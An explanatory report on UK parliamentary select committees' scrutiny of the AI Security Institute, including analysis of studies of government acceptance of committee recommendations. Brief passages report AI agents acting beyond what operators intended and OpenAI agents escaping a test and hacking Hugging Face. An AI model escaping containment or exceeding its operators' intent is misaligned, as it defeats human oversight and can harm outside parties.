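# How effective is legislative scrutiny at holding AI safety bodies to account

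## AI safety bodies and the committees that question them

An AI safety body is a government organisation that tests the most advanced AI models and advises ministers on their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. The United Kingdom set up the first one, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. Its counterparts abroad include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the European Union's AI Office. Legislative scrutiny is how a parliament checks on government between elections. In the UK, much of it happens in select committees, cross-party groups of members who follow a department or a subject, question the people in charge and publish reports with recommendations.

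AISI is hard for a committee to scrutinise because companies let it test their models voluntarily and much of what it learns stays confidential. Members of Parliament (MPs) are therefore trying to check an organisation that sees only what companies agree to show it. To judge how well they do this, we first need to establish who is accountable to whom.

### A research organisation inside government

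AISI grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Prime Minister announced the new institute on 26 October 2023. A week later the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, that the institute would put the taskforce on a more permanent basis (Donelan, 2023).

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out the institute's work. The institute was to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It would also do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The tests would cover whether a model could help a criminal attack computers or acquire a weapon, whether it caused social harms such as biased outputs, how easily someone could break its safeguards,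 and whether it might escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators.

The government said the institute would not regulate companies, certify models as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. That was still the position three years later. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, reports that the institute tests models before and after release, but that the UK has no specific law binding frontier AI companies. In its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anything will happen when the two disagree about a danger.

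In the AISI's founding paper, the UK government justified the institute partly on the ground that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems, since most testing then took place inside the companies and no outsider could verify the results. It is therefore fair to judge the institute by how publicly accountable it is.

The institute's purpose has already changed once. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons committee that shadowed his department. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer look at bias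 or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would still cover the risk that models might cause harm without a malicious user.

Most of the 2023 testing priorities survived, so the change described in the letter is smaller than the new name suggests. How the change was made matters more for accountability. Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He could drop a subject and add a team on his own authority because no Act of Parliament sets out what AISI is for, though ministers have promised one. The committee chair received an explanation after the public announcement, and MPs had no vote.

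### Who answers to whom

Companies answer to AISI, AISI to a minister, and the minister to a committee of MPs, but these relationships differ considerably in strength. The one between AISI and its minister is the strongest, because the institute is part of a government department and does what the minister tells it. Ministers answer to Parliament by long convention and because ignoring it would damage them politically. The companies are bound to AISI only by an agreement that either side can decline to renew.

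AISI's director appears before committees as a civil servant. Cabinet Office guidance, usually known as the Osmotherly Rules, tells civil servants to give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their direction. The reasoning is constitutional. Parliament can hold a minister responsible for what a department does, and can help to end the minister's career. If officials publicly argued for their own views on policy, it would be unclear whose policy it was, and the officials would find it hard to serve the next government. MPs who ask AISI's director whether voluntary testing is enough should therefore expect to hear the government's position. They can reasonably expect more from him on technical matters, such as what a test found.

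What would it mean for this chain to work? The usual definition of accountability comes from the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. That yields three tests for any link in the chain:

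- **Information.** Does the body tell the forum what it has done, in enough detail to judge it?
- **Answers.** When the forum asks a question, does the body reply to that question?
- **Consequences.** Can something follow if the forum is dissatisfied?

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, consequences need only be possible, and informal ones such as bad publicity count. Even so, the relationship between the companies and AISI meets the definition poorly. A company gives the institute information when it agrees to a test, and may well answer follow-up questions, but AISI cannot impose a penalty if it is dissatisfied with what it learns.

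Counting every reply as an answer can make scrutiny look more effective than it is. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied within a week. He confirmed that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, enclosed a newspaper article he had written, and said that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. A clerk would log the letter as answered, although the reply itself revealed little about what the government intended to do.

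### What a select committee can and cannot do

The House of Commons created the present system of select committees in 1979. Standing Order 152 provides for committees to examine the spending, administration and policy of each main government department and its associated public bodies. It also gives them power to "send for persons, papers and records". A committee chooses a topic, gathers written evidence, questions witnesses (usually in public and on camera) and publishes a report with recommendations.

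Committees' power to summon witnesses and papers is weaker than it sounds. *Still deviant?* (Bates, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the system, concludes that committees cannot in practice compel witnesses to attend, although most come when asked. Ministers are harder still to compel because they sit in Parliament, and a committee cannot order a fellow member to appear. Only the whole House could order a minister to attend or to release departmental papers, and the government normally commands a majority there. Committees also cannot amend laws, set budgets or dismiss anyone. On the test of consequences, their hold over AISI is therefore indirect, since they can embarrass the institute or its minister in public and hope the minister acts.

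By convention, the government has to reply to a committee's report within two months. The Commons prints the deadline on the reports, as on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), a report on digital government. There is no penalty for missing the deadline, and Bates and colleagues note that governments sometimes fail to respond at all and never have to do what a report recommends. *Guardrails for growth* came out on 18 November 2026, so the government's reply is due by 18 January 2027.

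Who sits on a committee affects how tough its scrutiny is. Until 2010 party leaders picked the members. Since then all MPs have elected the chairs by secret ballot, and each party's MPs have elected its share of the other members, which makes it harder for a government to keep its critics off. The governing party still nearly always has a majority. On the committee that published *Guardrails for growth*, seven of the eleven members are Labour, including the chair. A critical report from such a committee carries some weight because most of the members who agreed it want the government to succeed.

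The Public Accounts Committee examines how well departments spend money, and an opposition MP always chairs it. It works from investigations by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, whose auditors are independent of government and have a legal right to see departments' documents. This gives the committee an advantage over departmental committees in getting information. However, the auditors may ask whether a policy gives value for money but may not question the policy's merits. For example, they could examine whether AISI's budget buys good testing, but could not tell ministers that testing ought to be compulsory.

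The Public Accounts Committee also tends to return to its old recommendations. In May 2026 the top official at the science department wrote to it with revised delivery dates for six recommendations about the use of AI in government, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Those recommendations were not about AISI, but the habit of making a named official account for progress is useful and would transfer easily to scrutiny of AISI.

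The Liaison Committee consists of the chairs of the other select committees and questions the Prime Minister. In 2002 it drew up a list of core tasks for select committees, which now covers policy, implementation, administration, spending and matters of public concern. Under Byrne's chairmanship, it began reviewing that list in September 2026 and announced the review in *Purpose, policy, pounds and pressures* (2026).

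Access to the Prime Minister matters more now that AI policy is handled close to Downing Street. Byrne questioned Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister since the summer, about AI on 30 November 2026, and published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham read out part of a letter from AISI warning that companies were using AI to build their next models. The government published the full letter the same day, as he had promised (AI Security Institute, 2026). MPs and the public gained new information, but the questioning probably deserves little credit for it, because ministers seem to have planned the announcement anyway. The letter had reached Burnham only the day before, and he told the MPs that he wanted to use the occasion to start a new conversation about AI.

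### Which committee is responsible for AISI

Until July 2026, AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee scrutinised. The institute was among the published responsibilities of a junior minister in the department (*Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government*). Other committees could also take an interest. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both Houses, questioned Narayan about AI in February 2026 (UK Parliament), and the Business and Trade Committee questioned him on 8 July for its inquiry into *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

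Burnham then broke up DSIT. The government announced the changes on 22 July in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, describes Narayan as a minister who attends Cabinet and works across both departments. Two weeks after the announcement, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, as Civil Service World reported in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

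When departments change, the Commons usually converts an existing committee to match. This means the chair and members can stay in place, according to a guide by the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament. This happened in September 2026. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) set out the plan on the eve of the vote. Byrne's Business and Trade Committee would become the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the BIST Committee) and cover the enlarged department. Onwurah's committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, with an official remit covering only the Government Office for Science, the small office that supports the government's chief scientific adviser. It published evidence from its hearings on the *Machinery of government changes* (2026) under the new name.

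Neither remit includes the Cabinet Office, where AISI now sits. Another committee, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, has traditionally questioned the Cabinet Office, though its main business is the civil service and the constitution. It has a plausible claim to scrutinise AISI, but it is unclear whether AISI formally falls within its remit. At the end of November, the page footer below *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on the institute's website still placed AISI in a department that the government had broken up.

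In practice the BIST Committee has taken the lead. Narayan's double role gives it a basis for doing so, and the Cabinet Office has cooperated. On 13 October its permanent secretary, Cat Little, appeared with AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, at the committee's hearing on *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), and undertook to track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. Onwurah's committee also pursued AI safety that autumn.

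Routine scrutiny suffers when two committees take an interest in a body but neither is responsible for it, though in a single crisis two interested committees may be better than one responsible one. A responsible committee is expected to examine the body's budget every year and notice when a promised report fails to appear. If AISI formally belongs to neither of the committees that take an interest in it, neither has failed when that work goes undone. The reorganisation also left the MPs who had shadowed AISI's old department on a committee whose remit no longer covers the institute.

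### The institute, the policy and the companies

A committee looking at AI safety may be examining AISI's own conduct, the government's policy on AI, or the behaviour of AI companies. These subjects call for different evidence and witnesses, and committees sometimes move between them without saying so.

AISI's conduct includes the quality of its tests, its spending, its distance from the companies and its treatment of Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute in July 2026. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that AISI had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away. He asked for a reply within eight days and copied the letter to the minister. De Zoete gave evidence in public five weeks later. The upheaval in government that summer may explain some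 of the delay, and nothing shows that the letter caused the appearance. But a body that takes this long to arrange a meeting is doing badly on the test of answers, and a published rebuke copied to the minister is about as much consequence as a committee can impose by itself.

On the same day, Narayan gave MPs a stronger reason to scrutinise the institute. His written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), described incidents that summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human involvement, had acted beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported such incidents, and so had AISI, in its own work. MPs rely on AISI for evidence about unsafe behaviour, so how it contained its own agents became a question about its competence.

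Most of the scrutiny that autumn concerned matters other than AISI's own work. Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September about OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked pointed questions about incident reporting, the government's talks with developers and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked about a conflict of interest at ARIA, a government research funding agency whose chair had taken a job with Anthropic. None of her questions concerned how AISI does its work. *Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, all of them in the law around the institute, such as the lack of any power to demand access to a model or to halt its release.

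At the hearing on 13 October, MPs questioned all the witnesses in one afternoon. Former employees of AI companies were among the first, followed by representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and then a final panel of de Zoete and two senior departmental officials. This was a sensible way to compare accounts, since MPs could put the companies' description of their dealings with AISI to its director within the hour. But it also made the director one of three witnesses on a panel, and Byrne wanted to press the other two on when the government would act. Byrne said afterwards that they had admitted the government had not decided how or when to do so.

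Effective scrutiny of one of these subjects does not mean that scrutiny of another is effective. Suppose the government accepts the committee's case and gives AISI a legal right to test every frontier model before release. Parliament would have changed policy, and the companies would have a new duty. But MPs would still not know whether AISI's tests catch what they should, and the answer would matter more because an institute with legal powers can do more damage when it is wrong.

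## Counting the recommendations that government accepts

When a select committee wants AISI run differently, or the law around it changed, it makes a recommendation, and by convention the government replies. Both are public, so researchers can count them. The usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of a committee's recommendations that the government accepts, fully or partly, in its reply. The rate is simple to calculate but can easily be misread, and the best evidence on how to interpret it comes from one large study of the House of Commons.

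Meg Russell and Meghan Benton, of the Constitution Unit at University College London, published that study in 2011 as *Selective Influence*. They worked with the House's committee staff and followed seven departmental committees through the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010. The seven did not include the Public Accounts Committee, most of whose recommendations government accepts.

According to the Nuffield Foundation, which funded the work, Commons committees probably produced almost 1,500 inquiry reports in those thirteen years, containing almost 40,000 recommendations and conclusions. About 19,000 of these were aimed at central government. That was too many to check in full, so Russell and Benton took 1,831 of the recommendations to central government, roughly a tenth of the estimated total, and compared each with the government's reply. For 1,334 of them, they also looked for evidence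 of what the government did next. Their 56 interviews with committee members, parliamentary staff and civil servants revealed several kinds of influence that a count would not show.

### How to grade a reply

Before looking at the government's reply, Russell and Benton recorded each recommendation's type and the size of the change it sought. Types included calls for government to disclose something, issue guidance, spend money or change the law. They graded the size of the change as none or small, medium, or large. The medium grade was broad, ranging from a request for more resources to an amendment to an Act of Parliament.

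Russell and Benton then graded the reply on a five-point scale, from outright rejection to outright acceptance. An exchange from after the period they studied shows how the scale works. In 2012 the Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can ask a public body for the information it holds. Universities had complained that requests could force them to release research before they had finished it. Scotland's own Act exempted continuing research, and the committee recommended the same protection for the rest of the UK. The government replied that it was minded to introduce such an exemption. All the replies in the table except the top one are invented.

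| Grade | A reply to the universities recommendation that would earn it |
|---|---|
| Accepted outright | The government is minded to introduce the exemption (the actual reply) |
| Accepted in part | The government will exempt medical research but no other kind |
| Neither accepted nor rejected | The government is grateful for the evidence and will consider it |
| Rejected softly or in part | Existing exemptions seem adequate, though the government will watch for problems |
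| Rejected outright | The government does not agree that research needs an exemption |

Even the actual reply takes some judgement to grade, because "minded to" is not a promise and a strict coder could give it a lower grade. The government followed through, and Parliament created the exemption in 2014, but a coder working in 2012 could not have known that. A study of acceptance therefore needs a second stage that checks what happened.

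The line between the middle grade and a soft rejection is even harder to draw, because departments have many ways to avoid refusing outright. A long, friendly description of existing policy might be a refusal or a way to delay, and two sensible readers could disagree about which. Their disagreement would not change the acceptance rate, which counts only the two acceptance grades, but it would change how hostile the government looks.

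### What government said yes to

The government fully or partly accepted 40% of the committees' recommendations. That is a respectable share for committees that cannot compel anyone to act, but its significance depends on what they asked for.

Russell and Benton found that the government accepted 55% of recommendations that called for no change or a small one, 31% of those that called for a medium change, and 14% of those that called for a large one. A committee's overall acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on the size of the changes it requests. At these rates, a committee that makes 15 small recommendations and five large ones can expect the government to accept about nine of the 20. A committee that makes five small recommendations and 15 large ones can expect about five, even if it has the same standing with ministers.

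According to the Nuffield Foundation's summary, around 40% of recommendations called for a small policy change or for existing policy to continue, and only around 20% concerned flagship policies. The same summary reports that about a third of calls for significant change succeeded. This is higher than the 14% for large changes because "significant" also includes medium changes, which must have far outnumbered the large ones for the overall rate to reach 40%. The one-in-three figure is therefore weak evidence that committees can win major reforms.

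Acceptance also depended on the type of request. The government accepted 61% of recommendations to publish or hand over information, against 31% of those about funding and 28% of those about legislation. Disclosure is usually easy because the department already has the information, and releasing it commits nobody to a new policy.

That reasoning is weaker for AISI. Much of the information that MPs would most like to see concerns companies' unreleased models, and a company might stop cooperating if a minister published it against the company's wishes. The 61% is therefore probably too generous a benchmark for requests for such information, though it seems fair for things that AISI fully controls, such as its budget or staffing.

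Size and type overlap, because calls for legislation also tend to be calls for bigger changes. To separate them, Russell and Benton used regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with acceptance when the others stay the same. Larger requests were still less likely to be accepted, while requests for disclosure and for guidance were still more likely to be. Only 28% of calls for legislation were accepted, but asking for legislation had no statistically significant effect once the other characteristics were taken into account. Ministers probably turned these requests down because they were big, and the need for a law added little.

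The characteristics that the researchers had coded accounted for about a seventh of the variation in how government replied. The regression's adjusted R-squared was 0.143, on a scale from about zero (the characteristics don't help predict the reply) to one (they predict it perfectly). The rest of the variation must come from things that are hard to code, such as whether the recommendation was any good, whether the minister already agreed with it, what it would cost, and what was in the newspapers that week. Russell and Benton's rates are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens to a few hundred recommendations, but a poor guide to what happens to any single one.

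### From acceptance to action

At the second stage, Russell and Benton found that the government had carried out, fully or partly, 44% of the recommendations they could trace. This figure can't be compared directly with the 40% that government accepted, because the 40% is a share of all 1,831 recommendations and the 44% is a share of only 1,334. The researchers did not establish what happened to the other 497. The rate across the whole set would be about 32% if the government had carried out none of those, and about 59% if it had carried out all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing outcomes could change the result considerably.

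The government's reply to a recommendation was a good but far from perfect guide to whether it later acted. It carried out 84% of the recommendations it accepted in full and 21% of those it gave a soft rejection. A committee that assumes every fully accepted recommendation will be carried out will therefore be wrong about one time in six, and if it stops tracking soft rejections, it will miss the roughly one in five that the government later carries out.

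The Defence Committee's results look unusual by comparison. The government accepted 50% of its recommendations, well above the average for the seven committees, but Russell and Benton could confirm the implementation of only 34%. They linked the gap to information that was not public. The Ministry of Defence may have done what it promised where outside researchers couldn't check, or it may have agreed quickly and acted slowly, and nobody without access to its papers could tell which.

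This is the study's most important result for assessing scrutiny of AISI, since AISI also does much of its work in confidence. If a committee recommended that AISI test models for longer before release and the government agreed, the evidence of whether testers then got more time would be in correspondence between AISI and the companies. A researcher relying on published documents could easily record a kept promise as lapsed, or assume that a broken one had been kept.

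Russell and Benton distinguished between recommendations with no evidence of implementation and those with evidence that the government had not implemented them. Their published figures for these two groups contain a mistake. The row of totals in their table of outcomes gives 201 recommendations with no evidence of implementation and 259 with evidence of non-implementation, and the text repeats those numbers, but the columns add up to 259 and 201 respectively.

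The error does not change the 44% figure, but it does change how the failures should be described. In the corrected totals, more than half of them are cases where the researchers looked for evidence of action and found none, whereas the published totals make most of them look like proven refusals to act. Some of those 259 recommendations may have led to changes that were never recorded in a public document. There would presumably be more such cases for a secretive body.

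### Other researchers' counts

The idea of measuring committees' success is older than *Selective Influence*. Hawes (1991) wrote a doctoral thesis on how to do so, covering the first decade of the modern select committees. In a book two years later, he used government replies, interviews and case studies to examine committees' influence on environmental policy, and found that government had accepted 60% of recommendations.

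The drop from 60% to 40% cannot show whether committees lost influence, because Hawes looked at one policy area, in a different period and under different governments. Researchers also count recommendations differently. If a paragraph asks for a review, a deadline and some money, one coder may count one recommendation and another may count three. If government agrees only to the review, the first coder may record a partial acceptance, while the second records one success and two failures. Hawes thought that influence was often indirect, slow and hard to see.

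In *Assessing the Influence of Select Committees in the UK*, Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon studied the Commons Education and Skills Committee between 1997 and 2005. They read the government's replies to the committee, and they also searched the education laws that Parliament passed for provisions that matched its recommendations. Counting accepted recommendations gives the share of a committee's requests that it got, while starting from the laws gives an idea of how much of what government did had come from the committee. A committee cannot improve the second result by padding its reports with easy requests.

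The backward search misses everything that government does without passing a law, which includes most of departments' daily work. It would find nothing on AISI, because no Act governs the institute. Even when a report matches a law, the report may not have caused it, since the committee and the civil servants drafting the bill may have listened to the same experts. Hindmoor and colleagues also looked for signs of influence on Parliament, the media and the political parties, and interviewed politicians and officials. They found individual cases where the committee had affected policy but had trouble identifying a pattern.

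*An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, a more recent paper by Thomas Caygill, applies Russell and Benton's method to a narrower kind of inquiry. In post-legislative scrutiny, a committee returns to an Act some years after Parliament passed it to see whether it is working. Caygill coded all 20 full inquiries of this kind from both Houses between 2005 and 2017. He split up any recommendation that asked for more than one thing, which gave him 504 in all.

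The government accepted 39% of the recommendations Caygill counted, almost exactly Russell and Benton's figure. It rejected 36%, at least in part, and did not respond to 10%. Skipping an awkward recommendation in an otherwise full reply is less noticeable than ignoring the whole report. If Caygill had excluded the unanswered recommendations, the acceptance rate would have risen to about 43%. Under that method, a government could improve its apparent record by ignoring recommendations it disliked.

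Caygill also divided up the broad medium grade, with striking results.

| What the recommendation asked for | Share accepted, fully or partly |
|---|---|
| No action: support for existing policy or law | 64% |
| Small action: release information, issue guidance, hold a review | 53% |
| Lower medium: change a practice, run a pilot, provide money or training | 44% |
| Middle medium: change a policy, make or amend regulations | 27% |
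| Upper medium: amend powers in an Act, repeal clauses, legislate in some form | 17% |
| Large action: repeal all or part of an Act, or bring in a new one | 0% |

The last row covers only seven recommendations, of which the government rejected six. Even if ministers accepted large requests at Russell and Benton's rate of 14%, they would accept none out of seven about one time in three. The 0% is therefore weak evidence that such requests are hopeless. The steady fall in acceptance down the table is much stronger evidence, because it holds at every step.

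Caygill counts a call to put something on a statutory footing (to set out its existence, duties or powers in an Act) as a call for legislation. A recommendation for a new Act to give AISI legal powers would therefore belong in the bottom row. A recommendation that AISI publish more about its methods would go near the top, with better than even odds of acceptance. If a committee made both recommendations and government accepted only the second, the committee's acceptance rate would be 50%, but AISI would have no more power over companies than before.

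Russell and Benton found that government was more likely to accept recommendations from committees with an opposition chair, but Caygill found that it was less likely to. He suggests that arguments about legislation are more partisan than other committee work, so ministers are warier of opponents who want to reopen an Act. He may be right, but his result rests on just 20 inquiries. All the recommendations in one report share a chair, so his 504 recommendations provide far fewer independent tests of whether the chair's party matters. With so few inquiries, a single one can distort a result. Joint committees of both Houses seemed to do worse than ordinary ones, for example, and Caygill traces this to one inquiry into terrorism law. For now it would be unwise to rate Byrne's committee higher or lower because he belongs to the governing party.

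Counts from other countries are useful mainly as a warning about comparisons. Brennan's *Analysing government responses to committee reports* compared committees of Australia's federal House of Representatives with those of the New South Wales state parliament, and found that governments were less likely to accept the federal committees' recommendations. This may be because national governments face harder questions than state ones. Treating the gap as a difference in the committees' quality would first require evidence that their requests were of similar size.

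### The case against counting

Several scholars had raised good objections to acceptance rates long before *Selective Influence*. The most obvious is that a committee can raise its rate by asking for less. The Australian researcher Malcolm Aldons argued in 2000 that weak recommendations distort the results because governments accept them readily, and Russell and Benton themselves raised the possibility that committees make weak recommendations on purpose to look influential.

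Caygill asked five parliamentary clerks, the officials who run committees and help to draft their reports, about this. They said that committees sometimes consider how government is likely to react, but that members still make a recommendation they think important, whatever the likely reply. The clerks thought compromise within the committee mattered more. A report that every member supports has more influence than one that splits the committee along party lines, so members often soften recommendations to reach agreement. All 20 reports that Caygill studied were unanimous. Members also ask for a review when they lack the evidence to ask for anything firmer, and calls for research or a review were the second most common type of recommendation in his data.

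The clerks' explanation, that MPs water down demands to keep colleagues on board, is more flattering to committees than the suspicion that they do it to improve their statistics. The motive matters little to anyone using an acceptance rate, because in both cases the government gets an easier request and the rate goes up.

A second objection is that departments often accept recommendations to do what they had already decided to do. If a committee now recommended an Act of Parliament for AISI and ministers agreed, a coder would record a success for the committee, even though ministers had already promised such an Act. Comparing the recommendation with earlier government announcements would catch the obvious cases, but not plans that officials had made and not published. A committee that hears about those plans from its witnesses may recommend them in good faith.

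Vague wording also distorts both the acceptance rate and the implementation rate. Any minister can accept the recommendation that "the government should do more to ensure that AI testing is robust", since nobody could later show that the government had failed to do it. Such recommendations push up the acceptance rate, but they are difficult to trace, so many may never be counted in the implementation rate. A committee with a high acceptance rate and few traceable recommendations deserves some suspicion.

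Russell and Benton answer the critics mostly through the design of their study. They graded recommendations by size, so a reader can exclude the easy ones, and the government still accepted 31% of the medium requests. They also traced what happened after the government responded, to account for promises it dropped and recommendations it rejected but later adopted. They used interviews to look for influence that committees have other than through recommendations. Caygill calls acceptance "a crude way to measure committee impact" but defends it more modestly, as a way to see how government responds to committees and whether there is a pattern in what it rejects.

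This answers the complaint about easy recommendations fairly well, but does much less to answer the complaint about credit. Coders can judge a recommendation's size and type from its text, but no coding scheme can show what a government would have done without the committee's report. Russell and Benton's 40% is best read as a measure of how often government and committees end up agreeing publicly. Committees cause some of that agreement, but the count doesn't show how much.

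Acceptance rates are also less reliable for the handful of recommendations that any committee will make about AISI than for 1,831. If the government has a 40% chance of accepting each of a report's 20 recommendations, it could easily accept anywhere between four and 12 of them (20% to 60%) by luck alone. A committee whose acceptance rate rose from 30% one year to 50% the next might have done nothing differently.

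The remedy is to compare the number of recommendations accepted from each report with the number expected given their size. If the 20 recommendations consisted of five small requests, ten medium and five large, one would expect between six and seven acceptances at Russell and Benton's rates, or about a third. Seven acceptances would then be ordinary, despite being below the 40% average, but 14 would need explaining. The first thing to check would be whether the government had announced some of the 14 before the committee reported.

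## Scoring Parliament's recommendations on the UK AI Security Institute

By December 2026 the government had answered recommendations about AISI from two parliamentary committees. Its reply to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until January 2027. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) came out on 2 February, three months after the institute opened. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) followed on 28 May. Together they make eleven recommendations about the institute. That is few enough to grade one by one, but with so few, two or three hard-to-grade replies can change the result.

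### Choosing what to count

The Commons report ends with 62 numbered points. *Governance of AI*, Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, calls all of them recommendations, but the committee requests no action in many of them. Six come under the heading of the AI Safety Institute, AISI's name at the time. In three of those six, the committee praised the institute's team, commended its work and worried about its access to models. The government can accept these three points without doing anything, so counting them would inflate its score. The committee did request action in the other three, and in a point near the end of the list about who in government should handle existential risk, the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival.

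Five of the Lords recommendations name the institute, and two others do not name it but should be counted with them. One asks for safeguards against regulatory capture, which happens when a public body comes to serve the firms it deals with. The committee said in its summary that it wanted these safeguards in the institute as well as in DSIT, the department that then ran it. The other concerns conflicts of interest among senior appointees, and the committee's main example was the institute's chair.

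A Lords recommendation for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, with powers to suspend a release, is harder to classify. The count excludes it because it does not name AISI and mainly concerns the law on AI companies. It would have been the only large request on the list, and the government did not accept it. Ministers agreed that some binding rules would eventually be necessary but would not "rush to regulate".

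The Commons committee had also published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August 2023. It made nine recommendations, according to *Governance of AI Report*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. The Prime Minister announced the institute eight weeks later, so none of the recommendations could be about it.

### The eleven replies

The sizes and grades below follow Russell and Benton's scheme. The "subject" column shows whether the committee was mainly examining the institute, the government's AI policy or the companies. The numbers are the committees' own.

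| Recommendation | What the committee asked for | Size | Subject | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords 7 | Safeguards against regulatory capture and groupthink | Medium | Institute | Rejected softly |
| Lords 9 | Public information on how senior AI appointees' conflicts of interest are resolved | Small | Institute | Neither accepted nor rejected |
| Lords 15 | Advisers from outside security, such as ethicists and social scientists, and more secondments | Medium | Institute | Accepted in part |
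| Lords 29 | A published assessment of routes to catastrophe and their warning signs, then plans to reduce the risk | Medium | Institute | Neither accepted nor rejected |
| Lords 31 | Ways to track models after release, standard documentation, and a review of which models are safe to publish openly | Medium | Institute | Neither accepted nor rejected |
| Lords 34 | Techniques to identify and reduce harms to society, such as discrimination | Small | Institute | Accepted in part |
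| Lords 50 | Benchmarks for testing high-risk models, developed with industry, regulators and civil society | Medium | Policy | Neither accepted nor rejected |
| Commons 22 | Continued freedom for the institute to recruit the talent it needs | Small | Institute | Accepted in part |
| Commons 25 | Which unreleased models the institute had tested, what it found, and whether developers made changes | Small | Institute and companies | Rejected softly |
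| Commons 26 | Which models it could not get access to, why, and the names of any developers that refused | Small | Companies | Rejected softly |
| Commons 61 | National security bodies to lead on existential risk, with the institute in support | Medium | Policy | Neither accepted nor rejected |

The government neither clearly accepted nor clearly rejected any of the eleven recommendations. The format of its reply to the Lords committee made this easier. Donelan (2024), then the science secretary, answered the committee's points in batches, and a single passage covers points 23 to 36, including three of the AISI recommendations. The passage describes much work on AI risk but doesn't mention tracking models after release. Answering each recommendation separately would have made that omission obvious.

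Several grades are debatable, mostly because departments like to reply that they are already doing what a committee wants. Such a reply deserves an acceptance grade only if the work under way is the work that the committee asked for. Lords 34 passes this test. Donelan wrote that the first stage of AISI's testing would cover harms to society, which is what the committee wanted, though she promised ways to measure those harms and not ways to reduce them. However, the institute's founding paper had already listed social harms in November 2023, so the committee got a commitment that already existed. (The commitment lasted only until February 2025, when Kyle took bias out of the institute's work.)

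Lords 29 fails the test. The committee had found that there were no agreed warning signs for a sudden, dangerous jump in what AI can do, and it wanted AISI to publish an assessment setting some out "as an immediate priority". The minister pointed to a discussion paper her department had published before the report, and to a forthcoming international scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both dealt with catastrophic risk, but she did not say whether AISI would produce the assessment, so she neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. A generous coder might treat the international review as a partial substitute and record a partial acceptance.

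A generous coder could also upgrade Lords 50. The reply did not mention AISI setting benchmarks for high-risk models with outside help, but the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, later welcomed the government's work to develop safety tests for such models. Since she seemed fairly content, recording a non-answer may be too harsh. However, she welcomed the tests in general, while the recommendation was about who should have a say in designing them.

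The Commons grades are less certain than the Lords grades because they rest on lawyers' summaries of the government's reply. Those summaries mention no specific promise on recruitment, but they do mention a promise to put AISI on a statutory footing, which the government had still not fulfilled in December 2026. Commons 22 is graded as partially accepted because a government that wants to strengthen an institute presumably wants it to hire good people. A stricter coder would not count this as acceptance without a statement about hiring.

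The committee wanted the national security bodies to take the lead on existential risk. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary for technology lawyers, mentions a new central team in DSIT that would work with AISI and help departments reduce AI risks. This does not settle whether the national security bodies would lead.

The method can also miss commitments that go beyond the committees' recommendations. The promise of a statutory footing was the most significant thing the government said about AISI in either reply, but neither committee had asked for it, so it counts towards the acceptance rate only through the doubtful grade for recruitment.

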